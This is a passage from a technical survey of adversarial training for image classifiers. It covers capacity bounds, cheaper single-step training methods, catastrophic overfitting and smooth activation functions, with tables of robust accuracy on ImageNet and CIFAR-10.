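Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, measured capacity by the VC dimension. This is the largest number of points to which a class of functions can assign every possible combination of two labels. They considered n training points with d numbers each, where any two points are more than 2δ apart and an attacker can move each by up to δ. A class that can fit any labels on any such set of points, including everywhere the attacker can reach, must satisfy

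$$\text{VC dimension} \ge \Omega(nd)$$

where Ω means "at least some constant times". For fitting only the points themselves, networks with a VC dimension of order n log n are enough. Robust fitting thus needs more capacity by a factor of roughly d, the number of pixel values in an image.

This result has stronger assumptions than Nakkiran's examples in one respect, because the network class must fit arbitrary labels on every possible arrangement of the points. Real photographs of similar objects tend to have the same label, which makes them easier to fit. The theorem also applies only to fitting the training data. Gao and colleagues noted that extra capacity seemed to improve the training loss much more than robustness on new data, which matches the CIFAR-10 figures from 2017.

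Gao and colleagues also proved that adversarial training of a sufficiently wide network reaches a low loss on the attacks used in training. In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) objected that this proof needed a width exponential in the input dimension and an activation function not used in practice. They proved a version for ReLU networks that needs only polynomial width. In Gao and colleagues' analysis, more depth only worsens the bound, so this work supports wider networks but gives no reason to choose one as deep as ResNet-638.

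Bubeck and Sellke derived a more general relation between size and robustness. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a network with p parameters that fits its training data better than the noise in the labels should allow,

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the noise. With as many parameters as training images, L is at least of order √d. Keeping it constant as images get larger takes about nd parameters.

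The proof assumes isoperimetry, under which a smooth function of many variables takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function can hardly output +1 on many images and −1 on many others, so the probability that it fits n random labels is only about e to the power −nd/L². A network with p parameters can represent roughly e to the power p distinct functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², the relation above.

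They then made what they called a highly speculative estimate for ImageNet. They assumed an effective dimension about two orders of magnitude smaller than the number of pixels, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than that number suggests. With 14 million images, this gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust ImageNet networks of the time. They raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet simply because the networks were too small.

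The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. With the usual 1.28 million training images, it falls to about 1 to 10 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also mention a published estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension of ImageNet. Multiplying that by 1.28 million images gives only 51 million parameters, about twice the size of Inception v3. They had reasons to think that such estimates of dimension are too low for this purpose, but the range from 51 million to 10 billion is too wide to determine whether ResNet-152 was too small.

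*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the data and disputes that robust fitting needs close to nd parameters. It cites networks with 10 to 100 million parameters as large enough to fit ImageNet robustly. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), other work has extended the original law from squared error to the losses common in classification.

Fitting the training images is easier than achieving robustness on new ones. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that about nd parameters are enough to classify n training points in d dimensions correctly under attack, provided that the two classes are well separated. For low error on attacked test points, however, the required network size can grow exponentially with d, even if a linear function separates the classes. If the data varies in only k ways,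 the growth is exponential in k instead. These are worst-case results, but they show that a network can be large enough to fit its training set under attack and still be far too small to be robust on new images.

The number of parameters needed for robust fitting also depends on the size of the perturbation. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, expressed this size as a ratio ρ, the distance the attacker can move a point divided by half the distance between the closest two points with different labels. When ρ is small enough, robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting, up to logarithmic factors. They proved this only for ratios below 1/(5n√d), or about 3 in 10 billion for ImageNet images at the resolution of Inception v3, which is too small to cover realistic attacks. For larger ratios, the number of parameters they proved sufficient grows with the fourth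 power of ρ, and the number they proved necessary grows with its square.

By these bounds, doubling the perturbation limit could multiply the required size by 4 to 16 in the worst case. A network large enough at ε = 4 may then be much too small at ε = 16. This would explain why Rice and colleagues observed overfitting while Xie and Yuille suspected underfitting. Xie and Yuille trained their deeper networks only at ε = 16, so their results can't show whether depth helps less at smaller limits.

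## Cheaper adversarial training of ResNets, 2019 to 2020

Training one ResNet-152 with the feature-denoising recipe took 52 hours on 128 GPUs, which few research groups could afford. In 2019 and 2020, three groups trained robust ImageNet networks with much less computation. They mostly used limits of ε = 2 and ε = 4 and measured accuracy under untargeted attacks, so their scores aren't comparable with the random-target scores at ε = 16. One group also trained ResNets of three depths at ε = 4, a limit that Xie and Yuille's depth series did not cover.

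### "Free" training

A backward pass can deliver the gradient for the pixels and the gradient for the weights at the same time, but PGD training uses only one of them. Shafahi and colleagues used both. Their method, "free" adversarial training, works like this:

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images.
2. Run the network forward and backward once to get both gradients.
3. Update the weights with one gradient. With the other, move every value of the perturbation up or down by ε, then clip it to the limit.
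4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then go on to the next batch, starting from the perturbation left over from the last one.

"Adversarial Training for Free!" (2019) trains on each batch m times in a row and divides the number of passes through the data by m, so the total number of updates is the same as in ordinary training. The attack takes m steps per batch with almost no extra computation. The drawbacks are that each step uses a gradient from weights that have just changed, and that the network repeatedly trains on the same few images before moving on.

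They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 2 with different values of m and attacked it with untargeted PGD:

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.2% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 43.5% | 43.4% |
| Free, m = 6 | 60.6% | 42.0% | 41.9% |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.1% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Each network took less than 50 hours to train on one machine with four P100 GPUs. Accuracy hardly fell when the number of attack steps increased from 10 to 100, so these results show no sign of the fragility that longer attacks had exposed in logit pairing. Using more than four repeats lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

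On ImageNet, free training was faster than PGD training but produced a somewhat less robust network. At ε = 4, a ResNet-50 trained with m = 4 took 50 hours to train and had 31.8% accuracy under PGD-100, while the same network trained with PGD-2 took 174 hours and had 36.3%.

### Depth on a small budget

Shafahi and colleagues then used free training with m = 4 on deeper networks, again at ε = 4:

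| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | free | 60.2% | 32.8% | 31.8% | 1 |
| ResNet-101 | free | 63.3% | 35.4% | 34.3% | 1.7 |
| ResNet-152 | free | 64.4% | 37.0% | 36.0% | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD-2 | 64.1% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 3.5 |

Going from 50 to 152 layers raised accuracy under PGD-100 by 4.2 points. This shows that depth can also help against untargeted attacks, which removes one doubt about the depth series at ε = 16.

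The free-trained ResNet-152 nearly matched the ResNet-50 trained with PGD-2, on both clean and attacked images, and took about 30% less time to train. At ε = 4, adding layers might therefore be a better use of a fixed amount of computation than adding attack steps, at least when starting from a ResNet-50.

About half of the gain in accuracy under PGD-100 goes along with higher clean accuracy. The ratio of PGD-100 accuracy to clean accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.56. If it had stayed at 0.53, ResNet-152 would have scored 34.1% under PGD-100, a gain of 2.2 points instead of 4.2. By the same calculation, higher clean accuracy could account for 3.5 of the 4.5 points gained in Xie and Yuille's series.

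Depth may still matter less at smaller perturbation limits. From ResNet-101 to ResNet-152, accuracy under PGD-10 rose by 1.6 points here, compared with 2.8 in the denoising study at ε = 16. But the two studies used different training recipes and attack goals. Shafahi and colleagues also published only one run per network and no results for ordinary training of the deeper networks, so their comparison can't show whether adversarial training gained more from depth than ordinary training would have.

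### "Fast" training

Wong and colleagues went back to a single attack step. They suspected that free training worked mainly because its perturbation did not start from zero, and tried FGSM from a random starting point:

$$\delta = \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\left\{u + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+u, y)\right)\right\}, \quad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

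The step size α was 1.25ε. Each update takes twice as much computation as in free training, but the method is faster overall because it needs far fewer updates.

"Fast Is Better than Free" (2020) borrowed techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in fast non-adversarial training. The learning rate rose and fell once instead of dropping in stages, much of the arithmetic used 16-bit numbers, and training started on small images and moved to larger ones. The ImageNet run took 15 passes through the data.

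They trained ResNet-50 on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, a consumer model, and ran free training with m = 4 on the same machine. Robust accuracy is under untargeted PGD-50 with ten random starts:

| Training | ε | Clean | Robust | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
| Free | 2 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
| Fast | 4 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |
| Free | 4 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |

Fast training matched free training's robustness at ε = 2 and came within a point of it at ε = 4, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower at ε = 2 and 5.0 points lower at ε = 4. The 16-bit arithmetic explains only a small part of the reduction in training time, since fast training without it took 14.6 hours. When Wong and colleagues gave free training the same schedule and amount of computation as fast training, it reached 27.8% at ε = 4, although they had not tuned the schedule for free training.

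Single-step training had previously produced networks that only appeared robust, so "Fast is better than free" also tested small MNIST networks with formal verification, which covers every permitted change to an image. With changes limited to 0.1 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale (ε = 25.5 on a 0-to-255 scale), verified robust accuracy was 96.8% after fast training and 96.7% after PGD training. This verification was not feasible for ImageNet networks.

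### Penalizing a curved loss

Qin and colleagues, at DeepMind and Google, kept a multi-step inner search but made two steps do the work of thirty. An attack with few steps fails when the loss bends sharply near the image, so they penalized the bending directly. Writing L(x) for the loss at image x, they measured it by

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^{T}\nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

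This is the largest gap, over all perturbations within the limit, between the true loss and the straight-line prediction from the gradient at x. Suppose the loss at the original image is 0.2 and the gradient predicts that some perturbation will add 0.3, for a total of 0.5. If the true loss at the perturbed image is 2.5, the gap for that perturbation is 2.0.

The gap matters because it limits how much damage any perturbation can do:

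$$L(x+\delta) \le L(x) + \left|\delta^{T}\nabla_x L(x)\right| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

If all three terms on the right are small for every permitted δ, no perturbation can cause a high loss. The training objective therefore penalizes each of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(x) + \lambda\, \gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu \left|\delta_{LLR}^{T}\nabla_x L(x)\right|\right]$$

Here δ_LLR is the perturbation at which the straight-line prediction has the largest error, and λ and μ set the strength of the penalties. LLR stands for local linearity regularizer. For each batch, the program starts from a random perturbation, takes a few gradient steps to increase the prediction error, and then updates the weights to lower the whole expression.

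The classification loss applies only to clean images, as in the version of logit pairing that Engstrom and colleagues criticized. Unlike that version, this method uses penalties that bound the loss on altered images if the search finds the true maximum, which is not guaranteed. Qin and colleagues also computed the batch normalization statistics from the clean images alone, so the batches did not mix statistics from clean and altered images.

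A ResNet-152 trained at ε = 4 with two search steps kept 47.0% accuracy under the same untargeted attack that left the PGD-30 network with 39.7%. Its clean accuracy was 72.7%, 3.5 points higher than the PGD-30 network's. With 1,000 test images, each robust score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, which is too small to explain the 7.3-point gap.

On 128 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips, training took 7 hours instead of 36, about five times faster. The speedup was smaller than the cut from thirty search steps to two because the penalties contain a gradient, and differentiating a gradient with respect to the weights takes a lot of computation. Training also still required a large installation rather than a single workstation.

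Both penalties contributed to robust accuracy. With the gap penalty alone, it was 41.3%, only slightly higher than with PGD-30 training. The advantage did not extend to ε = 16, even with ten search steps.

### Why one step worked in 2020

Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step examples in 2016 and got almost no robustness to iterative attacks. Wong and colleagues thought the earlier examples had not been varied enough. FGSM from the original image changes every pixel value by exactly ε, and the method that Tramèr and colleagues used, which added a random step first, changed each value by either ε or zero. A network could become robust only to changes of those sizes. On MNIST, switching from Tramèr and colleagues' method to a start drawn uniformly at random and a full step raised average robust accuracy over ten runs from 34.6% to 86.2%.

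This variety in perturbation size turned out not to be essential. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 but enlarged every finished perturbation to the limit, so that each pixel value changed by exactly 8. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training.

"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" (2020) argued that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter, because the gradient predicts the loss better over a shorter distance. When the step size α is 1.25ε, some of the random moves and gradient steps cancel, and the typical change per pixel value at ε = 8 is only about 7. FGSM with a step of 7 and no random start reached 45.4% robust accuracy, nearly the same as the 45.6% with a random start, whereas a step of 8 with no random start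 reached 36.4%. All three figures are for networks trained with early stopping.

On ImageNet, the random start wasn't needed at all. Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the fast recipe on ResNet-50 with and without it, under PGD-50 with ten starts:

| ε | Plain FGSM | FGSM from a random start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| 4 | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| 6 | 20.6% | 0.1% |

Some other part of the training recipe must therefore explain the success in 2020. The 2016 training used perturbation limits of up to 16, gave clean images about 77% of the weight in the loss, and went through the data 187 times, compared with 15 in 2020. Any of these differences could have made the network more likely to settle into the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described. Nobody has tested them one at a time, but the small limit used in 2020 is a strong candidate, because single-step training also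 fails on CIFAR-10 once ε is large enough.

Accuracy under attack clearly improved from 2016 to 2020. At ε = 2, the 2016 network was 29.1% accurate under a targeted iterative attack, while a network trained with plain FGSM in 2020 was 42.1% accurate under an untargeted one, which is normally harder to withstand.

### Catastrophic overfitting

When single-step training fails, it often fails suddenly, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Within one or two passes through the data, accuracy under PGD drops to about zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training rises sharply.

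Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Around the 23rd pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass, so the gradient at an image was no longer useful for predicting the gradients around it.

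The FGSM-trained Inception v3 from 2016 reached 88.7% accuracy on FGSM images at ε = 8, so it looks much like a network after this collapse. The published figures don't show whether it was more robust earlier in training.

On CIFAR-10, a random start raised the highest workable perturbation limit from ε = 6 to ε = 9, but training still collapsed at ε = 10, where robust accuracy was 0%. Free training also collapsed at larger limits, and so did some runs with PGD-2. On ImageNet at ε = 6, training collapsed after only three passes, and the random start seems to have been the cause. This result comes from one run, because repeating it would have taken too much computation.

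Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and when they set it to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. Collapse therefore doesn't require a large network, though extra capacity could still make it more likely.

The simplest remedy is to run a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each pass through the data and stop training when accuracy on that batch drops sharply. The resulting network is usable but has had less training. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training with this rule reached 38.9% robust accuracy and 71.1% clean accuracy, compared with 46.1% and 83.8% for fast training that did not collapse.

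Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead added a penalty called GradAlign, which keeps nearby gradients pointing the same way:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(x), \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\right)\right], \quad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

At ε = 16 on CIFAR-10, FGSM with GradAlign kept 28.9% accuracy, while fast and free training both ended at 0.0% and PGD-10 training reached 33.2%. But the penalty made FGSM training about three times slower, which cancels much of the time saved. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, adapted the penalty of Qin and colleagues to single-step training with less added computation. Each pass took 1.5 minutes, compared with 1.3 for fast training, and their best version scored 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 41.5% for fast training.

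### Explanations and remedies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training images so that the network later responds to it instead of the picture. This fits the older finding that networks can predict a label from a single-step perturbation. Both accounts may describe the same event at different levels, and neither rules out the loss of local linearity.

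Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10, along with a running average of its weights. Between two saved versions, accuracy under PGD-10 attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's PGD-10 accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

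Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the averaged network to the collapsed one. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the way, although the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. Minimizing the training loss therefore barely favored the robust weights. Tramèr and colleagues had made a similar argument about the single-step objective in 2017, and Pan added measurements along the path between the two networks.

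As for prevention, *SORA* (2026) sorts many of the proposed remedies into added randomness, extra penalties and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty cheap methods under equal conditions, with three runs each. These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Training | AutoAttack | Training time |
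|---|---|---|
| PGD, with averaged weights | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 minutes |
| Single step, label information removed (LIET) | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 minutes |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 minutes |
| Free | 44.3% ± 0.2 | 33 minutes |
| Fast (FGSM from a random start) | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 minutes |
| Single step with a local linearity penalty (ELLE) | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 49 minutes |

The best single-step methods now come within half a point of PGD training in well under half the time. Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but on CIFAR-10 they surpass it only when compared with a PGD network that scored 44.3% without averaged weights. The spread over three runs in the last row is so wide that at least one run must have lost most of its robustness, which suggests that remedies based on linearity may be unreliable.

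Pan proposed resetting the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than 8 points below its best. Combined with a new single-step training loss, this method reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. None of its four runs collapsed, compared with two of four without the resets.

The evidence for the resets is limited because three of the four protected runs never triggered one. In the run that did, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the first reset by one pass, and the network ended at 7.9%. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets also fail for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights.

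Neither benchmark study went beyond Tiny-ImageNet, so neither tested whether the newer remedies would work on full ImageNet at ε = 6 or more, where fast training collapsed in 2020.

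## Smooth activation functions and larger EfficientNets, 2020

The 2019 and 2020 methods that reduced the compute needed for adversarial training mostly changed the attack used in training, not the network. In 2020, Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced smooth adversarial training, which instead changes one small part of the network, its activation function. This raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 under attack at ε = 4 from 33.0% to 42.3%, a larger gain than they got from tripling its depth. Other groups later found gains on ImageNet too, though some were much smaller, and results on CIFAR-10 are mixed.

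### The jump in ReLU's gradient

ReLU keeps positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, so its gradient is 1 for every positive input and 0 for every negative one. If a unit's input rises from −0.01 to +0.01, its contribution to the network's gradient goes from none to full. A tiny change to an image can switch many units on or off this way.

Ordinary training works well despite the jump in ReLU's gradient at zero, but adversarial training uses gradients both to alter the image and to update the weights. Xie, Tan and colleagues argued that ReLU harms both steps. Many units may switch on or off between the original image and the one a single-step attack produces, so the attack misses the most damaging images and the network trains on easier ones. Small changes can also make the gradient used to update the weights out of date.

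To test this, they kept ReLU in the forward pass, so that the network computed its outputs as before, and replaced only the gradient in the backward pass. The replacement came from a smooth approximation of ReLU called parametric softplus:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With α = 10, the gradient is 0.475 at −0.01 and 0.525 at +0.01. Farther from zero it soon approaches ReLU's 0 and 1.

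They trained each ResNet-50 with a one-step attack at ε = 4 and tested it with untargeted PGD-200 at the same limit:

| Where training used the smooth gradient | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight update only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Replacing ReLU's gradient helped more in the weight update than in the attack, and doing both gave nearly the sum of the two gains. This is good evidence that ReLU's gradient was part of the problem, because the network's forward computation stayed the same.

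### Replacing ReLU with SiLU

Xie, Tan and colleagues then replaced ReLU in both passes with several smooth functions. SiLU, also known as Swish, worked best:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

SiLU behaves like ReLU for large inputs, but it is smooth at zero and slightly negative for negative inputs. With SiLU, the ResNet-50 reached 42.3% accuracy under PGD-200, and its clean accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.7%.

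Changing only the backward pass produced 3.9 of the 9.3 points. The other 5.4 could come from a gradient that matches the forward pass, or from another property of SiLU, such as its response to negative inputs.

They came closer to isolating the effect of smoothness with the ELU function, which equals x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones. Its gradient jumps at zero unless α is 1. Raising α above 1 reduced robustness with ELU, but much less with CELU, a rescaled version whose gradient has no jump at any α.

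Researchers had already tried replacing ReLU. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tried several alternatives, including tanh, on Inception v3. Qin and colleagues had also used softplus successfully, according to *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020).

### Depth, width and image resolution

The experiments also tested the claim about depth. With ReLU, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 raised accuracy under PGD-200 by 6.4 points, to 39.4%. The ResNet-50 with SiLU, which is a third as deep, was still 2.9 points more accurate.

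Xie, Tan and colleagues also tried a ResNeXt-50 with four times as many filters in its main convolutions, and a ResNeXt-152 that combined extra depth, extra width and larger images:

| Network | ReLU, PGD-200 | SiLU, PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0% | 42.3% |
| Three times as deep (ResNet-152) | 39.4% | 46.0% |
| Four times as wide (ResNeXt-50) | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| Deeper, wider and with 380×380-pixel images | 46.3% | 51.2% |

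Enlarging the images from 224×224 to 380×380 pixels, with no other change, raised the ReLU network's accuracy under attack to 36.9% and helped the SiLU network too. Larger images give an attacker almost three times as many pixel values to change, but Xie, Tan and colleagues suggested that they also let the training attack find harder examples and give the network more capacity.

Extra depth helped less with a smooth activation function. Tripling the depth added 6.4 points with ReLU but 3.7 with SiLU, and the combined changes added 13.3 points with ReLU but 8.9 with SiLU. The ReLU networks may have partly needed better gradients rather than more layers. Size still mattered, since the largest SiLU network did much better than the smallest. These are single runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

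Extra depth had barely changed the ratio of robust to clean accuracy in the series of ResNets with up to 638 layers, but switching ResNet-50 from ReLU to SiLU raised this ratio from 0.48 to 0.61. Nearly all of the gain in robust accuracy from the switch therefore came from images that the network already classified correctly without an attack.

Later work supports the advantage of depth over width. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained many ImageNet networks of about 26 million parameters, the size of ResNet-50. To compare width with depth, they divided the number of filters in each stage by the number of blocks and averaged the result over all stages except the last. The most robust networks averaged between 7.5 and 13.5, compared with 32 for ResNet-50, so they were deeper and narrower. By the same formula, ResNet-152 averages about 15 and the wide ResNeXt-50 averages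 128. The match with Xie, Tan and colleagues' results is only suggestive, because they let the networks grow, whereas Peng and colleagues traded width for depth at a fixed size. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) also found deep, narrow networks more robust at equal computation, using much smaller images.

### EfficientNets up to L1

EfficientNets increase depth, width and image resolution together by a fixed rule, and they use SiLU by default. Xie, Tan and colleagues trained the whole series with the one-step method. Accuracy under PGD-200 rose from about 38% for the smallest network, B0, to about 58% for B7. The larger EfficientNet-L1 reached 58.6%, less than one percentage point above B7.

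EfficientNet-L1 also classified 82.2% of clean images correctly, more than an ordinary ResNet-152 does. Under attack at ε = 4, its accuracy was 11.6 points higher than the previous record of 47.0%, set by Qin and colleagues with a ResNet-152. However, Qin and colleagues had tested their model against a stronger attack.

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less in the larger network. With SiLU, ResNet-50 lost 7.1 points compared with ordinary training, falling from 76.8% to 69.7%. EfficientNet-L1 lost 1.9 points, falling from 84.1% to 82.2%. The larger network's errors also increased less in proportion to its original error rate. With adversarial training, ResNet-50 misclassified 31% more clean images, while EfficientNet-L1 misclassified 12% more.

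The two networks also differ in architecture and training recipe, so size is not the only possible reason. A ResNet-50 trained with the EfficientNet recipe might have lost less. For the same reason, the 16.3-point gap between the two networks under attack does not measure the effect of size.

### Checks for gradient masking and tests with AutoAttack

All these networks trained on single-step examples, which had often produced networks that only seemed robust. Xie, Tan and colleagues therefore tried longer attacks and larger perturbation limits. Accuracy levelled off as they added steps and kept falling as they raised the limit, as it should if the attack works. They concluded that smooth activation functions did not cause gradient masking. But both checks used PGD, so a different kind of attack could still have lowered accuracy further.

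AutoAttack, the suite of several strong attacks, provided such a test. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 with a one-step attack at ε = 4 for 100 passes through the data, once with ReLU and once with GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU. Two of these researchers had also worked on the 2020 study.

| Activation function | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
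|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 66.8% | 34.2% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| GELU | 67.4% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

AutoAttack lowered both robust scores by about 5 or 6 points compared with PGD-100, but the advantage of the smooth function grew from 8.0 to 9.1 points. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) independently tested the published GELU network on 1,000 images and measured 36.7%, which agrees with the 35.5% within sampling error. A smooth activation function therefore does make ResNet-50 more robust, at least with this training recipe.

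Neither study tested EfficientNet-L1, so its 58.6% has weaker support. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) reported 47.6% under AutoAttack at ε = 4 and described this as the state of the art on ImageNet among networks on a public leaderboard. If AutoAttack lowered EfficientNet-L1's accuracy by about 5 points, as it did the GELU ResNet-50's, the network would score about 54%, well above 47.6%. Either it was unusually robust for its time or PGD-200 overstated its robustness by more than 5 points.

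### Smaller gains in shorter training

Other groups repeated the change on ResNet-50 at ε = 4 with much less training:

| Study and change | Attack | With ReLU | With smooth function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, SiLU | PGD-10 | 30.6% | 34.1% |
| Peng and colleagues, GELU | PGD-10 | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Croce and Hein, GELU | Two AutoAttack methods | 28.1% | 29.6% |
| Croce and Hein, GELU, with a different first layer | Two AutoAttack methods | 27.4% | 33.4% |

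Peng and colleagues used the fast training method of Wong and colleagues, and Croce and Hein trained for 16 passes, starting from ordinarily trained networks. Every change helped, but only by 1.5 to 6.0 points, compared with 9.3 in 2020. The 1.5-point gain is hard to distinguish from chance, since each score comes from 1,000 images and has a sampling error of about 1.4 points.

In the last row, the network's first layer divides the image into non-overlapping patches, as Vision Transformers do. This layer did not help the ReLU network under these attacks, but it raised the benefit of GELU from 1.5 to 6.0 points. The benefit of a smooth activation function therefore seems to depend on the rest of the network.

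Training length may explain some of the difference too. Croce and Hein's ReLU network scored 28.1% after 16 passes, while Bai and colleagues' scored 26.4% after 100. With GELU, the scores were 29.6% and 35.5%, so only the smooth network seems to have benefited from longer training. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies also used different optimizers and starting weights, but it is consistent with the overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed in ReLU networks on ImageNet at the same limit.

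### Smoothness or low curvature

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) studied this overfitting on CIFAR-10 in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They argued that the important property of an activation function is low curvature, meaning that its slope never changes quickly, rather than smoothness. They measured curvature by the largest value of the second derivative for a smooth function, and by the difference between the slopes on either side of the kink for a function with one.

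They trained ResNet-18 networks with PGD-10 at ε = 8 for 200 passes and tested them with PGD-20 from five starting points:

| Activation function | Smooth | Attacked training images | Attacked test images, end of training | Attacked test images, best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | yes | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | no | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| GELU | yes | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| SiLU | yes | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
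| LeakyReLU, slope 0.5 | no | 52.7% | 48.7% | not reported |

LiSHT had the highest curvature of the smooth functions tested, and it overfitted even more than ReLU. LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by 0.5 instead of setting them to zero. It has a kink, but its slope changes only from 0.5 to 1, and it limited overfitting about as well as SiLU. Smoothness was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to limit overfitting.

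Reducing overfitting did not make the CIFAR-10 networks more robust. At the best point in training, ReLU was 1.7 points ahead of SiLU. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, SiLU was far ahead at the end of training, with 24.3% against 18.8%, but the best results during training were almost equal, at 25.8% and 25.9%. SiLU therefore had no advantage in these experiments if training was stopped at the right time.

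This doesn't refute the ImageNet results, because Singla and colleagues trained with a ten-step attack instead of a single-step one. A multi-step attack recomputes its gradient at each step, so the jump in ReLU's gradient at zero should weaken it less. Xie, Tan and colleagues had claimed that smooth functions both strengthen a weak attack and improve the weight update, and only the first benefit should disappear with more attack steps.

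Other CIFAR-10 results are mixed. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* reports that SiLU raised accuracy under attack by 0.8 points, or by 1.1 with additional unlabeled training images. Other smooth functions did not reliably help, and the paper concludes that ReLU "remains a good choice". *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that a smooth function helped a ResNet-18 but that ELU did worse than ReLU. Huang and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to weight decay, the penalty on large weights. In their experiments, smooth functions helped only when this penalty was not applied to γ and β, the scale and offset in batch normalization. They kept ReLU in their own robust network.

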